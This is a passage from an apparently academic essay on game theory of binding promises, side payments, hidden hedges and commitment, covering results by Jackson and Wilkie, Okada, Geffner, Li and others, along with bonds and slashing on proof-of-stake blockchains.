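Neither player now gains by defecting, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. When both cooperate, their payments to each other cancel out. A promise of exactly 1 leaves each player indifferent between cooperating and defecting, but a promise of 1.1 would make cooperating strictly better whatever the other player does. In the retailers' game, defecting on a cooperator adds 2, so promises of 2.1 would have the same effect.

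Many economists would expect this. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if everyone's rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people who affect each other will agree on the outcome with the largest total payoff. For example, if one player would gain less by defecting than the other would lose, the other can pay it not to defect. But this reasoning shows only that a good set of promises exists, not that each player would choose to make its part of that set.

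### A promise to pay 20

Geffner and colleagues illustrate the danger with a version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each must swerve or go straight. Driver 1's payoffs are listed first.

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Driver 1 goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The drivers reach the best total payoff, 3, when driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight. That outcome is already an equilibrium without a contract. But driver 1 prefers the reverse, where it gets 2, so it promises to pay 20 to driver 2 if driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight.

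| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 swerves | 0, 0 | −19, 22 |
| Driver 1 goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

Going straight is now better for driver 1 in both columns. Driver 2 can see this and swerves. Driver 1 gets 2 instead of 1, driver 2 gets 0 instead of 2, and the total falls from 3 to 2. Driver 1 goes straight, so never pays the 20. Like the house buyer's bet in Schelling's essay, the promise works because it makes giving way too expensive for driver 1.

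Driver 2 could make a similar promise, to pay 20 if it swerves while driver 1 goes straight. If both drivers made their promises at the same moment, each would do better by going straight, so they would crash and get −10 each. Neither driver would make its promise if it expected the other's, so this is not an equilibrium. It would still happen if each driver assumed that it was the only one making promises.

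### What each player could get alone

In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000; published version 2005), Jackson and Wilkie work out when cooperation survives such promises. In their model, the players announce their promises simultaneously and then play the game. Promises are binding and public, can depend on everyone's actions, and cost nothing to make. No player has private information.

Their test for two players uses what they call the solo payoff, which is the most a player could secure if it were the only one able to make promises, assuming the worst equilibrium for that player whenever the game has several. An equilibrium of the original game survives if and only if it gives each player at least its solo payoff. For promises to support an outcome that wasn't an equilibrium before, that outcome must also give each player at least its solo payoff, but this isn't always sufficient.

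This is because a player can always undo the other's promises. Suppose each retailer is expected to promise the other 2.1 for cooperating. The first retailer could instead announce that it will hand back anything it receives for cooperating, and will pay the second retailer 1.1 if the second cooperates while the first defects. The payoffs are then as follows, with the first retailer's listed first.

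| | Second retailer cooperates | Second retailer defects |
|---|---|---|
| First retailer cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First retailer defects | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

The first retailer will defect whatever happens, and the second earns 1.1 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. The first therefore gets 3.9, compared with 3 under the fair deal. It can get as close to 4 as it likes by lowering the payment towards 1, so its solo payoff is 4, and the second retailer's is the same. A fixed set of promises would be stable only if the retailers got at least 8 between them, and the game never yields more than 6. In any equilibrium, at least one retailer would therefore have to choose its promises at random, so that the other cannot be sure of undoing them. Jackson and Wilkie are unsure whether random promises can ever restore full efficiency in games that fail the test.

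Geffner and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma passes the same test. In their game, a player gains 1 by defecting whether the partner cooperates or defects, but in the retailers' game, a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. This matters because whenever the gain is larger against a cooperator, a player can do better by paying the other a small amount to cooperate and then defecting. Jackson and Wilkie give a similar pair of Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which players rank the outcomes the same way but promises can support cooperation in only one of the games.

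They also show that promises can eliminate an efficient equilibrium. In one game with three actions per player, one equilibrium gives each player 2, and two others give one player 3 and the other nothing. Each player can use promises to force the equilibrium it prefers, so both solo payoffs are 3, and none of the game's equilibria survives, including the efficient one.

This happens because each player uses its promises to move the game towards the outcome that pays it most, which need not be the outcome with the largest total payoff. The usual causes of failed contracts, such as hidden information, legal costs or weak enforcement, play no part. Coase's conclusion does hold in the model when only one player harms the other, as when a factory pollutes a laundry, because the laundry's best promise then leads the factory to the efficient output.

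### A third player

Jackson and Wilkie's results are far more encouraging for three or more players. Every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium, and promises can support any outcome that leaves everyone at least as well off as in some equilibrium of that game.

Promises to several people are harder to undo. Suppose one of the retailers promises that if it defects, it will pay 10 to its partner and 10 to an outsider. To free the retailer from these promises, the partner would have to give it 20 but would receive only 10. The outsider doesn't have to do anything in the game, and adding one is enough to make mutual cooperation possible for the retailers. Jackson and Wilkie compare the outsider to someone holding a deposit.

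But the result assumes that players change their promises one at a time. Jackson and Wilkie point out that if all but one of the players can act together, they can again undo the remaining player's promises, and the difficulties of the two-player case return. In the retailers' case, one retailer and the outsider could form such a group, just as they can cancel a bond's effect by agreeing on a private refund.

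### Offers that need consent

Jackson and Wilkie's players cannot turn down a promise, except by promising to give the money back. In real contracts, both sides normally have to agree. Yamada's *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments* (2003) shows that a simple right to refuse payments is not enough to secure cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. To deter the first player from defecting, a deal must make it owe money when it defects on a cooperator, so the second player has to agree in advance to accept payments in that case. The first player can then refuse everything offered to it and change what it pays in that case to just enough to keep the second player cooperating.

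Yamada finds that cooperation becomes possible if players can make their acceptance depend on the offers. Each player agrees to accept the payments only if the other has offered exactly the expected terms. If one player changes its offer, the other rejects the payment and both defect. This resembles the program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, except that the players compare promises instead of code.

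In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2016) model a full negotiation, in which a contract binds only if everyone who might pay or receive money under it signs. They set aside equilibria in which the players fail to sign a contract that all of them would prefer. With two players, the outcome is then always efficient. With more than two, it can be inefficient if players are free to stay away from the negotiations.

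Okada (2018), in *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract*, illustrates the problem with four people who can contribute to a public good. Each has 10 units of money, and every unit contributed is worth 0.4 to each of the four. Nobody contributes without a contract. If all four sign a contract to contribute everything, each ends up with 16. If one stays out, the other three still gain by contributing among themselves, ending up with 12 each while the one who stayed out has 22. The total is then 58 instead of 64, but each person would like to be the one who stays out.

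Cooperation is therefore harder for two players than for larger groups when promises need no consent, but the reverse is true when contracts need signatures and players can refuse to negotiate.

Okada argues that the outcome that gives the absentee 22 shouldn't be final, because all four players could still renegotiate and share the missing 6, for example by taking another 1.5 each. In his model, players can join later and any new contract needs the consent of everyone taking part. If the chance that talks end after each round is small enough, there is an efficient equilibrium in which everybody joins at once. Under a further condition on how much groups gain by growing, everyone eventually joins in all equilibria of the type he studies.

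Consent also changes how the players divide the gains. In Okada's version of the polluting factory, the factory earns 1 and the laundry earns nothing if there is no contract. The highest possible total is 1.25. If the laundry can announce a payment without the factory's consent, it offers just enough to change the factory's output and keeps the whole gain of 0.25. If both must agree and have equal bargaining power, they split the gain equally, so the factory gets 1.125 and the laundry gets 0.125.

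### Small promises in many rounds

Geffner and colleagues keep promises that need no consent but limit their size. They use this game, with player 1's payoffs first.

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 plays B | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Player 2 always does better with A, so both play A and get nothing, although they would get a total of 7 if both played B. If player 1 can make any promise, it has no reason to share much of that total. It could promise player 2 a payment of 1.1 if both play B, and also promise 3 if both play A, which would commit player 1 to B. Player 2 would then get −1.9 from B and −2 from A, so it would choose B and end up worse off than if player 1 had been unable to pay it anything.

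As a remedy, Geffner and colleagues propose a protocol with many rounds. In each round, every player may add promises to pay another player or destroy money, up to a small cap for each outcome. Everyone sees the new promises and then votes on whether to continue. If anyone votes to stop, the players play the game with the promises made so far. Geffner and colleagues prefer this to a final vote in which any player could cancel all the promises, because they think it unrealistic to let players void each other's binding contracts.

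With a cap of 1, player 1 raises the amount it will pay player 2 if both play B by 1 in each of six rounds. The payoffs for that outcome move from (10, −3) to (9, −2), then (8, −1), and so on until they reach (4, 3). The players then stop adding contracts and play B. If either player deviates at any stage, they stop adding contracts immediately and both play A.

The threat is credible because both playing A remains an equilibrium throughout. A player who switches to B from that outcome loses 2, and promises are capped at 1 per round so that a single round cannot give it a reason to switch. In the Chicken game, driver 1 would have to promise more than 11 to make going straight its better choice whatever driver 2 did. With a cap of 1, that would take twelve rounds, and driver 2 could end the promising after any of them.

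The retailers can use the protocol too. In each round, both promise to destroy another 0.1 if they defect on a partner who cooperates. After 21 rounds, a lone defector gets 2.9 instead of 5, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Until then, a retailer that departs from the plan faces mutual defection and gets 1. In effect, each retailer builds up a bond in instalments, much as Schelling's two donors to the Red Cross split up their gifts. Geffner and colleagues compare the method to disarmament, in which countries give up weapons in steps small enough that neither side becomes an easy target.

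Their main theorem covers finite games with any number of players. If a target divides the largest possible total among the players and gives each of them strictly more than some equilibrium of the original game, then for some cap the protocol has an equilibrium that reaches the target. The original equilibrium must also be "non-degenerate", which roughly means that small changes in the payoffs do not destroy it. Most equilibria meet this condition, but Geffner and colleagues show why it matters with a game in which both players get 5 in an equilibrium where each is indifferent between two actions. One player can break that equilibrium with an arbitrarily small promise and move play to an outcome that gives that player 9 and the other 2.

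The theorem does not give a practical value for the cap, and a smaller cap means more rounds. It also doesn't guarantee that the players choose the good equilibrium, although bad equilibria must stay close to the original game because any player can stop after the first round.

The threat also works only if the players carry it out when they would both prefer not to. After four promises in the example, both playing B is already an equilibrium, which gives player 1 a payoff of 6 and player 2 a payoff of 1. If player 1 stops there, the plan requires both to play A and get nothing. But if player 1 expected player 2 to relent, it would stop there and get 6 instead of 4.

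The proof also assumes that everyone knows all the payoffs, and Geffner and colleagues leave the case of private information open. The cap can limit only promises that players make inside the protocol. Driver 1 could promise its 20 to an outsider, with the same effect on its choice. Requiring the other player's consent to contracts leaves the same gap, because driver 2 is not a party to that promise.

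### Contracts that play the game

On a blockchain, a player can deploy a smart contract, a program that runs automatically and that its creator can no longer control. It can pay money and make its owner's moves. In *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) use "side contract" only for a program that makes its owner's moves, which is narrower than the meaning used so far. They call a game side contract resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when every player may deploy such a program, in any order. Order can matter because later programs can respond to earlier ones.

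The paper's simplest example of a game that fails has two players and a coin. Player 2 chooses whether to give player 1 the coin, and player 1 then chooses whether to set off a nuclear weapon that would ruin both. Normally player 2 keeps the coin, because player 1 would never carry out a threat to set off the weapon. But if player 1 can first deploy a program that sets off the weapon unless player 2 gives up the coin, player 2 gives it up.

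Failing the test isn't always bad. The retailers' game fails it too, because one retailer could deploy a program that cooperates only if the other's program is bound to cooperate, and both would then get 3 instead of 1. Under the definition, any change from what a game's designer expected counts as a failure, whether or not it is harmful.

Landis and Schwartzbach test two published smart contracts for selling goods between strangers. Analysts had already shown that both are secure if the players simply make their own moves.

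In one, by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, the goods are digital. The seller publishes a fingerprint of the file, and both sides put down a deposit. The seller then submits a file, which the buyer accepts or rejects. If the buyer rejects it, the contract compares the file with the fingerprint. A buyer who rejects the right file still pays for it and also loses the deposit.

Suppose the file is worth 10 to the buyer, the price is 6 and the deposit is 2. An honest sale gives the buyer 4. But the seller can first deploy a program that submits the right file only if the buyer has committed to rejecting it, and otherwise submits a wrong one. A buyer who doesn't commit gets its money back and ends up with 0. A buyer who commits gets the file, pays 6 and loses the deposit, which leaves 2, so the buyer commits. The attack works only if the buyer can deploy a program too, because the seller submits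 the file before the buyer accepts or rejects it and could not otherwise make its choice of file depend on the buyer's decision.

The seller receives the same amount from this attack as from an honest sale, so the result depends on Landis and Schwartzbach's assumption that a player prefers to hurt the other when its own payoff is the same either way. That assumption is sensible for testing security, but it may not predict well what ordinary sellers do.

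The other contract, by Schwartzbach, resists these attacks. If the buyer rejects the goods, the seller can concede or contest the dispute. If the seller contests, both parties have deposits at stake, and an outside judge who is right more than half the time decides who gets the money. A seller who forced the buyer into a false dispute would risk a mistaken ruling, so the seller prefers an honest sale.

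Two contracts that do almost the same job can therefore differ in whether they resist attack, and this is hard to check in larger games. A fast method exists for two-player games in which the players take turns and see every move, which covers both sales contracts. For games with three or more players, Landis and Schwartzbach show that the problem is NP-hard even if only one player can deploy a program, so no method can be fast on every such game unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In general the problem is PSPACE-hard, which is thought to be harder still. These results describe the worst case, so a particular market with many agents could still be easy to analyse.

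Their follow-up, *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023), renames the property "Stackelberg resilience". It proves that if a game is resilient when a given number of players can bind themselves in this way, it is also resilient when fewer can. A designer who has shown that a game is resilient when every player can deploy a program therefore doesn't need to check the cases in which fewer can.

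### Payments between an adviser and the one advised

Promises can also affect whether one player believes another. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies an adviser who knows something the decision-maker does not. One example is a shopkeeper who knows whether a product is defective but profits from selling it either way.

Suppose a working product is worth 10 to the customer, a defective one is worth nothing, the price is 6 and half the products are defective. A customer who can't trust the shopkeeper expects to lose 1 on average and doesn't buy. If the shopkeeper promises to pay 7 for any defective product sold, he loses 1 by selling one, so he recommends only products that work and the customer has good reason to believe him. The customer can also be the one who promises a payment, such as a tip to a technician for a successful repair, so that the technician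 doesn't push a replacement.

In Geffner's model, the players make these promises before the adviser learns the facts, and a court can check the facts afterwards. The effect of the promises depends on who makes them and in what order.

If only the adviser can promise, or the adviser promises first, the total payoff never falls below what the best uninformed decision would give, though even the most favourable equilibrium can fall short of the best outcome. If the person being advised promises first, there is always an equilibrium with the largest possible total, and it is easy to compute. But there may also be equilibria with a lower total than any equilibrium of the game without promises.

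Simultaneous promises offer neither protection. They can lead to a lower total than every equilibrium of the original game, even when each player's promise is its strict best response to the other's. The best outcome may again be unreachable. Two agents that publish their guarantees and tips at the same time could therefore both be worse served by advice than if neither could promise anything.

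## What partners infer when positions are hidden

In all of these models, everyone can see the promises. But a hedge bought from an outsider is usually private. This privacy can undermine an agreement even if nobody has hedged, because each partner has to allow for the possibility that the other has.

Suppose each retailer can join the agreement, with bonds of 3 on both sides, or stay out. If either stays out, both defect and get 1. A partner who joins gets 3 if the other agent has no hedge, and 0 if the other agent has one and defects. Joining is worthwhile only if the partner puts the chance of a hidden hedge below two thirds. If its estimate is higher, the partner stays out, and both get 1 instead of 3 even if the other agent has never placed a bet. The partner can base its estimate on what the other agent could gain from a hedge and on anything it has seen of that agent's trades.

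### Seeing a commitment through noise

A commitment normally works because the other side sees it. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) asked what happens when the other side sees it almost perfectly. His example can be read as a story about two firms. The payoffs used here are from Turocy (2016), *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, with the leader's listed first.

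| | Follower gives way | Follower holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader expands | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader holds back | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader earns 1 more by holding back than by expanding, whatever the follower does. So if the firms choose at the same time, the leader holds back, the follower holds firm, and each gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader does better to expand, because the follower then gives way and the leader gets 5.

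Now suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's move that is right 99% of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader will expand will dismiss any report of holding back as an error and give way. But then the leader can get 6 by holding back, so the follower can't be certain that the leader will expand. The only equilibrium in which neither firm chooses at random is the one from the simultaneous game, where the follower ignores the report and the leader gets 4. The same argument holds if the report is wrong only once in a million times. Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first.

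Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this result depends on ignoring equilibria with random choices. They show that the game also has a mixed equilibrium that stays close to the original outcome when the noise is small. In the example, the leader expands 99% of the time. A report that it held back is then as likely to be true as false, so the follower gives way only about half the time in response. The leader's payoff averages 4.99. Turocy finds that such an equilibrium exists as long as the report is right at least three quarters of the time. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend the result to larger groups. Unless the payoffs are unusual, at least one outcome of the noise-free game still approximately holds with a little noise.

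*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested the two predictions on economics students playing a similar game for money. At each noise level, 20 leaders and 20 followers played five rounds, never meeting the same opponent twice. When the report was wrong 1% of the time, 13 leaders made the committing move in the first round and 19 in the last. When it was wrong 10% of the time, 7 did so in the first round and 14 in the last. The higher noise level discouraged leaders from committing at first, but with experience they moved away from Bagwell's prediction.

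### A noisy report about a hedge

An agent's partner may also see imperfectly whether the agent has hedged. Suppose one retailer's agent can buy a claim of 2 at a price of 0.1, as before, and the partner gets a report on whether the agent has bought it, then decides whether to join. A hedged agent gets 3.8 if the partner joins and 0.8 if the partner stays out, because it has lost the premium.

If the partner were certain that the agent never hedged, it would dismiss every bad report as a mistake, and the agent could hedge safely. So in equilibrium, the agent hedges just often enough that a bad report leaves the partner undecided.

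| Report | How often the agent hedges | Agent's average payoff | Partner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 1% of the time | 2% | 2.99 | 2.94 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 18% | 2.94 | 2.45 |
| None | 67% | 1.40 | 1.00 |

A fairly accurate report therefore preserves most of the gains, and the partner bears most of the cost of its errors. With no report, the partner joins only one time in five. (All three rows assume that somebody keeps selling the claim at 0.1, which in the last row would probably have to be a rival who wants the breach.)

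Even a perfect report may do little good if the partner has to pay for it. *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) shows that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the leader's move gives both players the same payoffs as if the move were hidden. A follower who is sure what it would see has no reason to pay to look. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational. In the retailers' game, the partner can keep the agent mostly honest by checking at random. If a perfect check costs 0.1, then in one equilibrium the partner checks about 27% of the time, the agent hedges 10% of the time, and the partner's payoff averages 2.7 instead of 3.

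### Contracts that outsiders cannot read

An owner can also commit itself through the contract it gives its agent, for example by paying the agent to refuse low offers. This works if the other side can read the contract. Katz (*Game-Playing Agents*, 1991) asked whether it can also work when the other side can't read it.

Katz concludes that hiring an agent under a hidden contract doesn't change the equilibrium outcomes if two conditions hold and are common knowledge. Some contract must solve the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and the owner and agent must value income and effort in the same way. The outcomes then stay the same because the other side assumes that the owner has privately given the agent whatever incentives suit the owner best. Katz adds that these conditions typically fail. When they do, terms that an owner writes to motivate its agent, or to share risk with it, can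 also commit the agent. For example, an owner might limit what its purchasing agent can spend to guard against mistakes. A seller could believe in that limit without seeing it, because the owner has a good reason to impose it regardless of its effect on the negotiation.

The other side can also learn from the fact that a contract exists. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example in which a proposer divides $6 by offering a responder either $1 or $5. If the responder refuses, both get nothing, so a responder acting alone would accept $1. The responder can instead hire a delegate for a total cost of $0.50. A "tough" contract pays the delegate to refuse the low offer and accept the high one, and a "weak" contract pays it to accept either. The proposer can see whether the responder has hired a delegate, but not which contract they signed.

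With a weak contract, the responder would end up with $0.50, which is less than it would get by bargaining in person. A proposer who assumes that the responder had a sensible reason for hiring a delegate will therefore infer that the contract is tough and will offer $5, of which the responder keeps $4.50. In another equilibrium, the proposer would assume a weak contract and the responder hires nobody, but Koçkesen and Ok argue that the beliefs behind it are unreasonable. They also assume that the responder and the delegate can't renegotiate in private.

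The same reasoning could count against an agent. A partner who sees it pay an unknown counterparty just before signing will wonder what the payment was for. The payment may have bought a hedge against keeping its word, but honest agents may also want insurance against mistaken penalties.

Privacy can prevent cooperation even when nobody wants to hide anything. Han and Xiong (2023), in *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment*, give an example of two companies that deal with the same agent. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only the second cooperates, the first gets 8 and the second loses 8. In every other case both get 0. If contracts are public, the first company can commit to cooperating, and the second can leave its choice open until it sees that contract, then cooperate. If the contracts and the agent's messages are all private, no equilibrium has both companies cooperating.

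### Borrowing on the weakest borrower's terms

A partner may read every term of a promise and still not know what the promiser would lose by breaking it. Li (2026) studies this case in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, using a loan as the main example.

An issuer of debt offers an interest rate r. An investor then chooses an amount i to invest, which costs him i + i²/2 in total and is worth 2i to the issuer. When the debt falls due, the issuer can repay i(1 + r) or renege. If she reneges, a court takes her endowment, worth θ, and gives it to the investor. She therefore repays only if i(1 + r) is no more than θ, so the endowment serves as collateral.

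An investor who expects repayment makes ri − i²/2, which is largest when i equals r. The issuer then keeps r − r², which is largest at a rate of 1/2. But the investor will believe in repayment only if r(1 + r) is no more than θ. The issuer's best credible rate therefore solves

r(1 + r) = θ,

up to a maximum of 1/2. An endowment of 0.75 supports a rate of 0.5 and gives the issuer 0.25. An endowment of 0.3125 supports a rate of only 0.25 and gives her 0.1875. Call these issuers strong and weak.

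Now suppose the investor can't tell a strong issuer from a weak one. If he took an offer of 0.5 as proof of strength, he would invest 0.5. A weak issuer would then make the same offer, renege, and get 2 × 0.5 − 0.3125 = 0.6875.

The investor could instead accept 0.5 from everyone and allow for some defaults. If 95% of issuers are strong, he invests 0.425. The strong issuers repay and get 0.2125, while the weak ones renege and get 0.5375. The investor averages about 0.106, compared with 0.031 if every issuer offered 0.25. Everyone is better off than at the safe rate. This is an equilibrium as long as the investor assumes that anyone offering a different rate is weak.

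Li rules it out with the Intuitive Criterion, a test that In-Koo Cho and David Kreps introduced in 1987 for beliefs about unexpected offers. If one type of player would lose by making the offer whatever the other side believed, while another type could gain, the other side should conclude that the first type didn't make it.

| Rate offered | Investment | Strong issuer gets | Weak issuer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
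| 0.25, and all repay | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5, and only the strong repay | 0.425 | 0.2125 | 0.5375 |
| 0.42, if the investor is sure of repayment | 0.42 | 0.2436 | 0.5275 |

Suppose an issuer unexpectedly offers 0.42. The investor will invest at most 0.42, even if he is sure of repayment. A weak issuer never pays the interest, so she cares only about the size of the investment and would be worse off with this offer. A strong issuer does pay interest, and the lower rate saves her more than the slightly smaller investment costs her. By the criterion, the investor must conclude that the issuer is strong. Every strong issuer then wants to switch to 0.42, and the arrangement at 0.5 breaks down.

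Li proves that every arrangement in which some issuers repay and others renege fails in this way. In the only outcome left, every issuer offers 0.25 and gets 0.1875, as if the investor knew they were all weak. This is true whether one issuer in two is weak or one in a million. The outcome passes the test because a weak issuer would gain at least as much as a strong one from any other offer, so the investor can always suspect that a weak issuer made it.

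The weak point of this argument is the criterion, which compares the offer of 0.42 with the 0.5375 that a weak issuer was getting before. Once the strong issuers have moved to 0.42, a weak issuer can no longer get 0.5375, so she will follow them, and the investor will stop treating 0.42 as a sign of strength. A strong issuer who foresaw this might never make the offer. Li notes that the criterion is one of the weakest standard tests and that several stricter ones lead to the same payoffs. Even so, in this example it eliminates an outcome that all three parties prefer to the one that remains.

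The general theorem allows any number of types. A second version covers breaches that destroy value, as when a government agency withholds payment from a supplier and pays a penalty that compensates nobody. A third version allows the other side to refuse to deal. In that version, if the weakest type's terms are not worth offering, the whole market shuts down.

Information about promisers therefore helps only if it raises the worst case. If a rating agency certified that an issuer's endowment was at least 0.5, every issuer with the certificate could offer a rate of about 0.37 and get 0.232. That includes an issuer with an endowment of 0.75, who would get 0.25 if the investor knew her exact endowment.

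### Whether the theorem covers hedges

A hedge reduces what an agent loses by a breach, just as a small endowment does in Li's model. But an issuer in that model has her endowment from the start, whereas an agent chooses its hedge, so the similarity does not establish that partners will treat every bonded agent as if it were hedged.

A hedge that an owner already holds for unrelated reasons, such as a blanket insurance policy on all of its agents, comes closest to the model. The policy exists before the offer, the partner can't verify it, and because the owner has already paid the premium, it affects only what the agent gets from a breach. If the agent instead buys its hedge after seeing the terms, the size of the hedge depends on the deal, and the partner has to predict it from the terms.

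The partner also needs a reason to think some agents are hedged. The weakest type in the theorem may be very rare, but it has to exist. If partners refused to deal with anyone who might be hedged, hedges would never pay out and agents would stop buying them, which would make it safe to deal again. This is why the agent in the earlier example hedges only some of the time. Without any report, it averages 1.4, not much better than the 1 it would get from a partner who always assumed the worst.

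Another difficulty is that a hedge brings in outside money. In the loan example, a default without a hedge only moves money from the issuer to the investor. If a strong issuer buys a claim that pays 0.4375 when she reneges, she loses only 0.3125 by reneging, like a weak issuer, but the investor still receives the full 0.75. Together they gain 0.4375 from the default, and none of Li's theorems allows for that. A bond that goes to a neutral holder after a breach fits the theorems better. As long as the claim is smaller than the bond, a breach still costs the parties money overall, as the government agency's penalty does.

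An extension of the theorem to hedges would have to let agents choose their hedges at prices sellers would accept, and show that some agents still choose large ones. It would also have to change the timing, because the retailers act simultaneously, while Li's issuer decides whether to repay after the investor has committed his money. Until that is done, it is only a conjecture that partners will treat every bonded agent as hedged.

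### What changes when the parties deal repeatedly

Halac (2012), in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, reaches a different conclusion about long relationships. In this model, an employer privately knows how good her alternatives are outside the relationship. Good alternatives weaken her promises much as a hedge would, because she would lose little if the relationship ended. Halac gives the example of a union that can't tell whether a firm plans to close its factory and move away, in which case the firm might no longer care about its reputation.

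If the employer has the bargaining power, she wants to understate her alternatives so that the worker trusts her promise of a bonus and works hard, after which she can refuse to pay. If the worker has the bargaining power, the employer wants to overstate her alternatives to get a larger share of the gains. An agent with a hedge could face either temptation. It would hide the hedge from a partner it planned to betray, but it might exaggerate the hedge to a partner who was driving a hard bargain.

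Private information therefore shapes these contracts, whereas in Li's model every type ends up with the same payoff. Li suggests that the difference comes either from the repeated relationship or from how the earlier papers choose among equilibria. Secrecy does harm in both approaches. In a 2008 version of Halac's paper, hidden alternatives always make incentives less efficient. The approaches differ on whether the other side can ever learn what those alternatives are. In a later two-period model, Halac finds that when the parties care enough about the future, this information comes out only if the informed side has bargaining power and sometimes reneges. If hedges work the same way, a partner may have to suffer some breaches to learn which agents were hedged.

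### Proving that there is no hedge

Li's strong issuer can't prove how much she owns. If she could, she would get 0.25 instead of 0.1875, so she would pay up to 0.0625 for the proof. When proof is free, every issuer with more than the minimum has a reason to provide it, and investors will take silence as a sign of weakness. Economists call this unraveling. Unraveling could also help unhedged agents, because they would gain from disclosing their accounts and hedged agents would not.

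Unraveling can fail, and DiGiovanni and Clifton review several reasons. Proof may take resources to produce, or the other side may not know whether a silent player can provide any. This uncertainty can hurt honest agents. Suppose 30 of 100 agents are hedged, and the partner joins with all 100 and averages 2.1. If it starts asking for proof, and 60 of the 70 honest agents can supply it, 30 of the remaining 40 are hedged. That share, 75%, is above the two-thirds limit, so the partner refuses to deal with them. Its average rises only to 2.2, while ten honest agents lose their deals because they cannot prove that they are honest.

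Proving a position can also reveal too much. In an example that DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt from research on war, one country proposes how to divide a territory, and the other can accept or fight. The first country thinks the second is probably weak, so it offers little, and a strong opponent will fight. The second country could let inspectors confirm its strength, but they would also find the weak point in its defences. Without an inspection, the first country would have to guess which of two locations is the weak point, and a wrong guess would do it too much harm to be worth the risk. A strong country therefore refuses the inspection, and the two countries go to war. Similarly, records proving that a retailer's agent has no hedge might also reveal what the retailer pays its suppliers.

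DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each player submits a device that reveals its private information only to players whose devices will do the same, and then plays its part in an agreed outcome. If one player submits a different device, the others share their information among themselves, tell that player nothing and punish it. In the war example, the strong country would admit inspectors only if the other country had already bound itself to the agreed division and to leaving the weak point alone.

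Players that can make conditional commitments and verifiably disclose private information can provably sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what it could expect if the others punished it. An efficient equilibrium is therefore always available. In earlier work by Françoise Forges, players could make conditional commitments but could not prove their private information, so an agreement also had to leave nobody with a reason to lie about it. That restriction rules out efficient outcomes in some kinds of bargaining, and verified disclosure removes it.

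The devices can also be programs. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend Oesterheld's simulating program so that it simulates what the other programs would reveal and what they would do. Like the original, their version sometimes cooperates without checking, so a player can still gain slightly by deviating. If the program has a 1% chance of skipping the check, the gain is at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game, or 0.1 for the retailers.

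A partner who reads an agent's code may find the private information in it before agreeing to anything. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each agent could place a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies would inspect each other there and report only what their commitments allow, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else.

In this model, a private fact such as a country's strength is fixed before the game begins, but an agent could still buy a hedge after the copies had finished their inspection.

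## Deposits and insurance: blockchains and proposals for AI agents

Blockchains already run machine-enforced bonds on a large scale. On a proof-of-stake blockchain such as Ethereum, computers called validators check transactions and vote on which ones to add to the shared ledger. Anyone running a validator must lock up a deposit, called a stake, in the chain's own currency. Ethereum's minimum is 32 ether, which Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2026) value at more than $100,000 in *Your Loss is My Gain*. A validator that signs two conflicting versions of the ledger leaves proof of its breach, and the software can confiscate some or all of its stake without a judge, a penalty called slashing.

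An attacker usually tries to profit from the breach by sending coins to an exchange, withdrawing dollars, and then getting validators to approve another version of the ledger in which the coins never moved. In the kind of protocol that *STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and Kannan, 2024) analyses, this requires validators with a third of the total stake. The paper calls a chain safe if the least an attacker must spend or lose exceeds the most the attacker can gain.

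### What slashing does to a bribe

Suppose an outsider tries to bribe validators into joining an attack. Each validator has a stake of 100 and earns 5 for honest work. The outsider offers each of them 6 if the attack fails and 1 if it succeeds.

| Validator's choice | Payoff if the attack fails | Payoff if the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, no slashing | 105 | 0 |
| Accept, no slashing | 106 | 1 |
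| Refuse, with slashing | 105 | 100 |
| Accept, with slashing | 6 | 1 |

The first two rows assume that a successful attack makes the currency worthless. Validators who refuse the bribe would lose the value of their stakes along with those who accept it, so this prospect doesn't deter them from accepting. Accepting is better by 1 in both columns, and the outsider can buy a third of the validators for next to nothing.

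Slashing imposes the loss on each validator who joins the attack. To win over a validator, the outsider now has to offer more than 105 if the attack fails and more than 100 if it succeeds, so a successful attack costs at least a third of the total stake. In June 2023, when Ethereum's validators had staked about $33 billion, that came to $11 billion.

The last two rows assume that the currency keeps its value after the attack. If its price falls by 40% whatever one validator does, a validator who refuses the bribe is left with 60, so a bribe of just over 60 is enough to persuade them. A stake in the chain's own currency is therefore a weaker deterrent against attacks that would lower the currency's price further.

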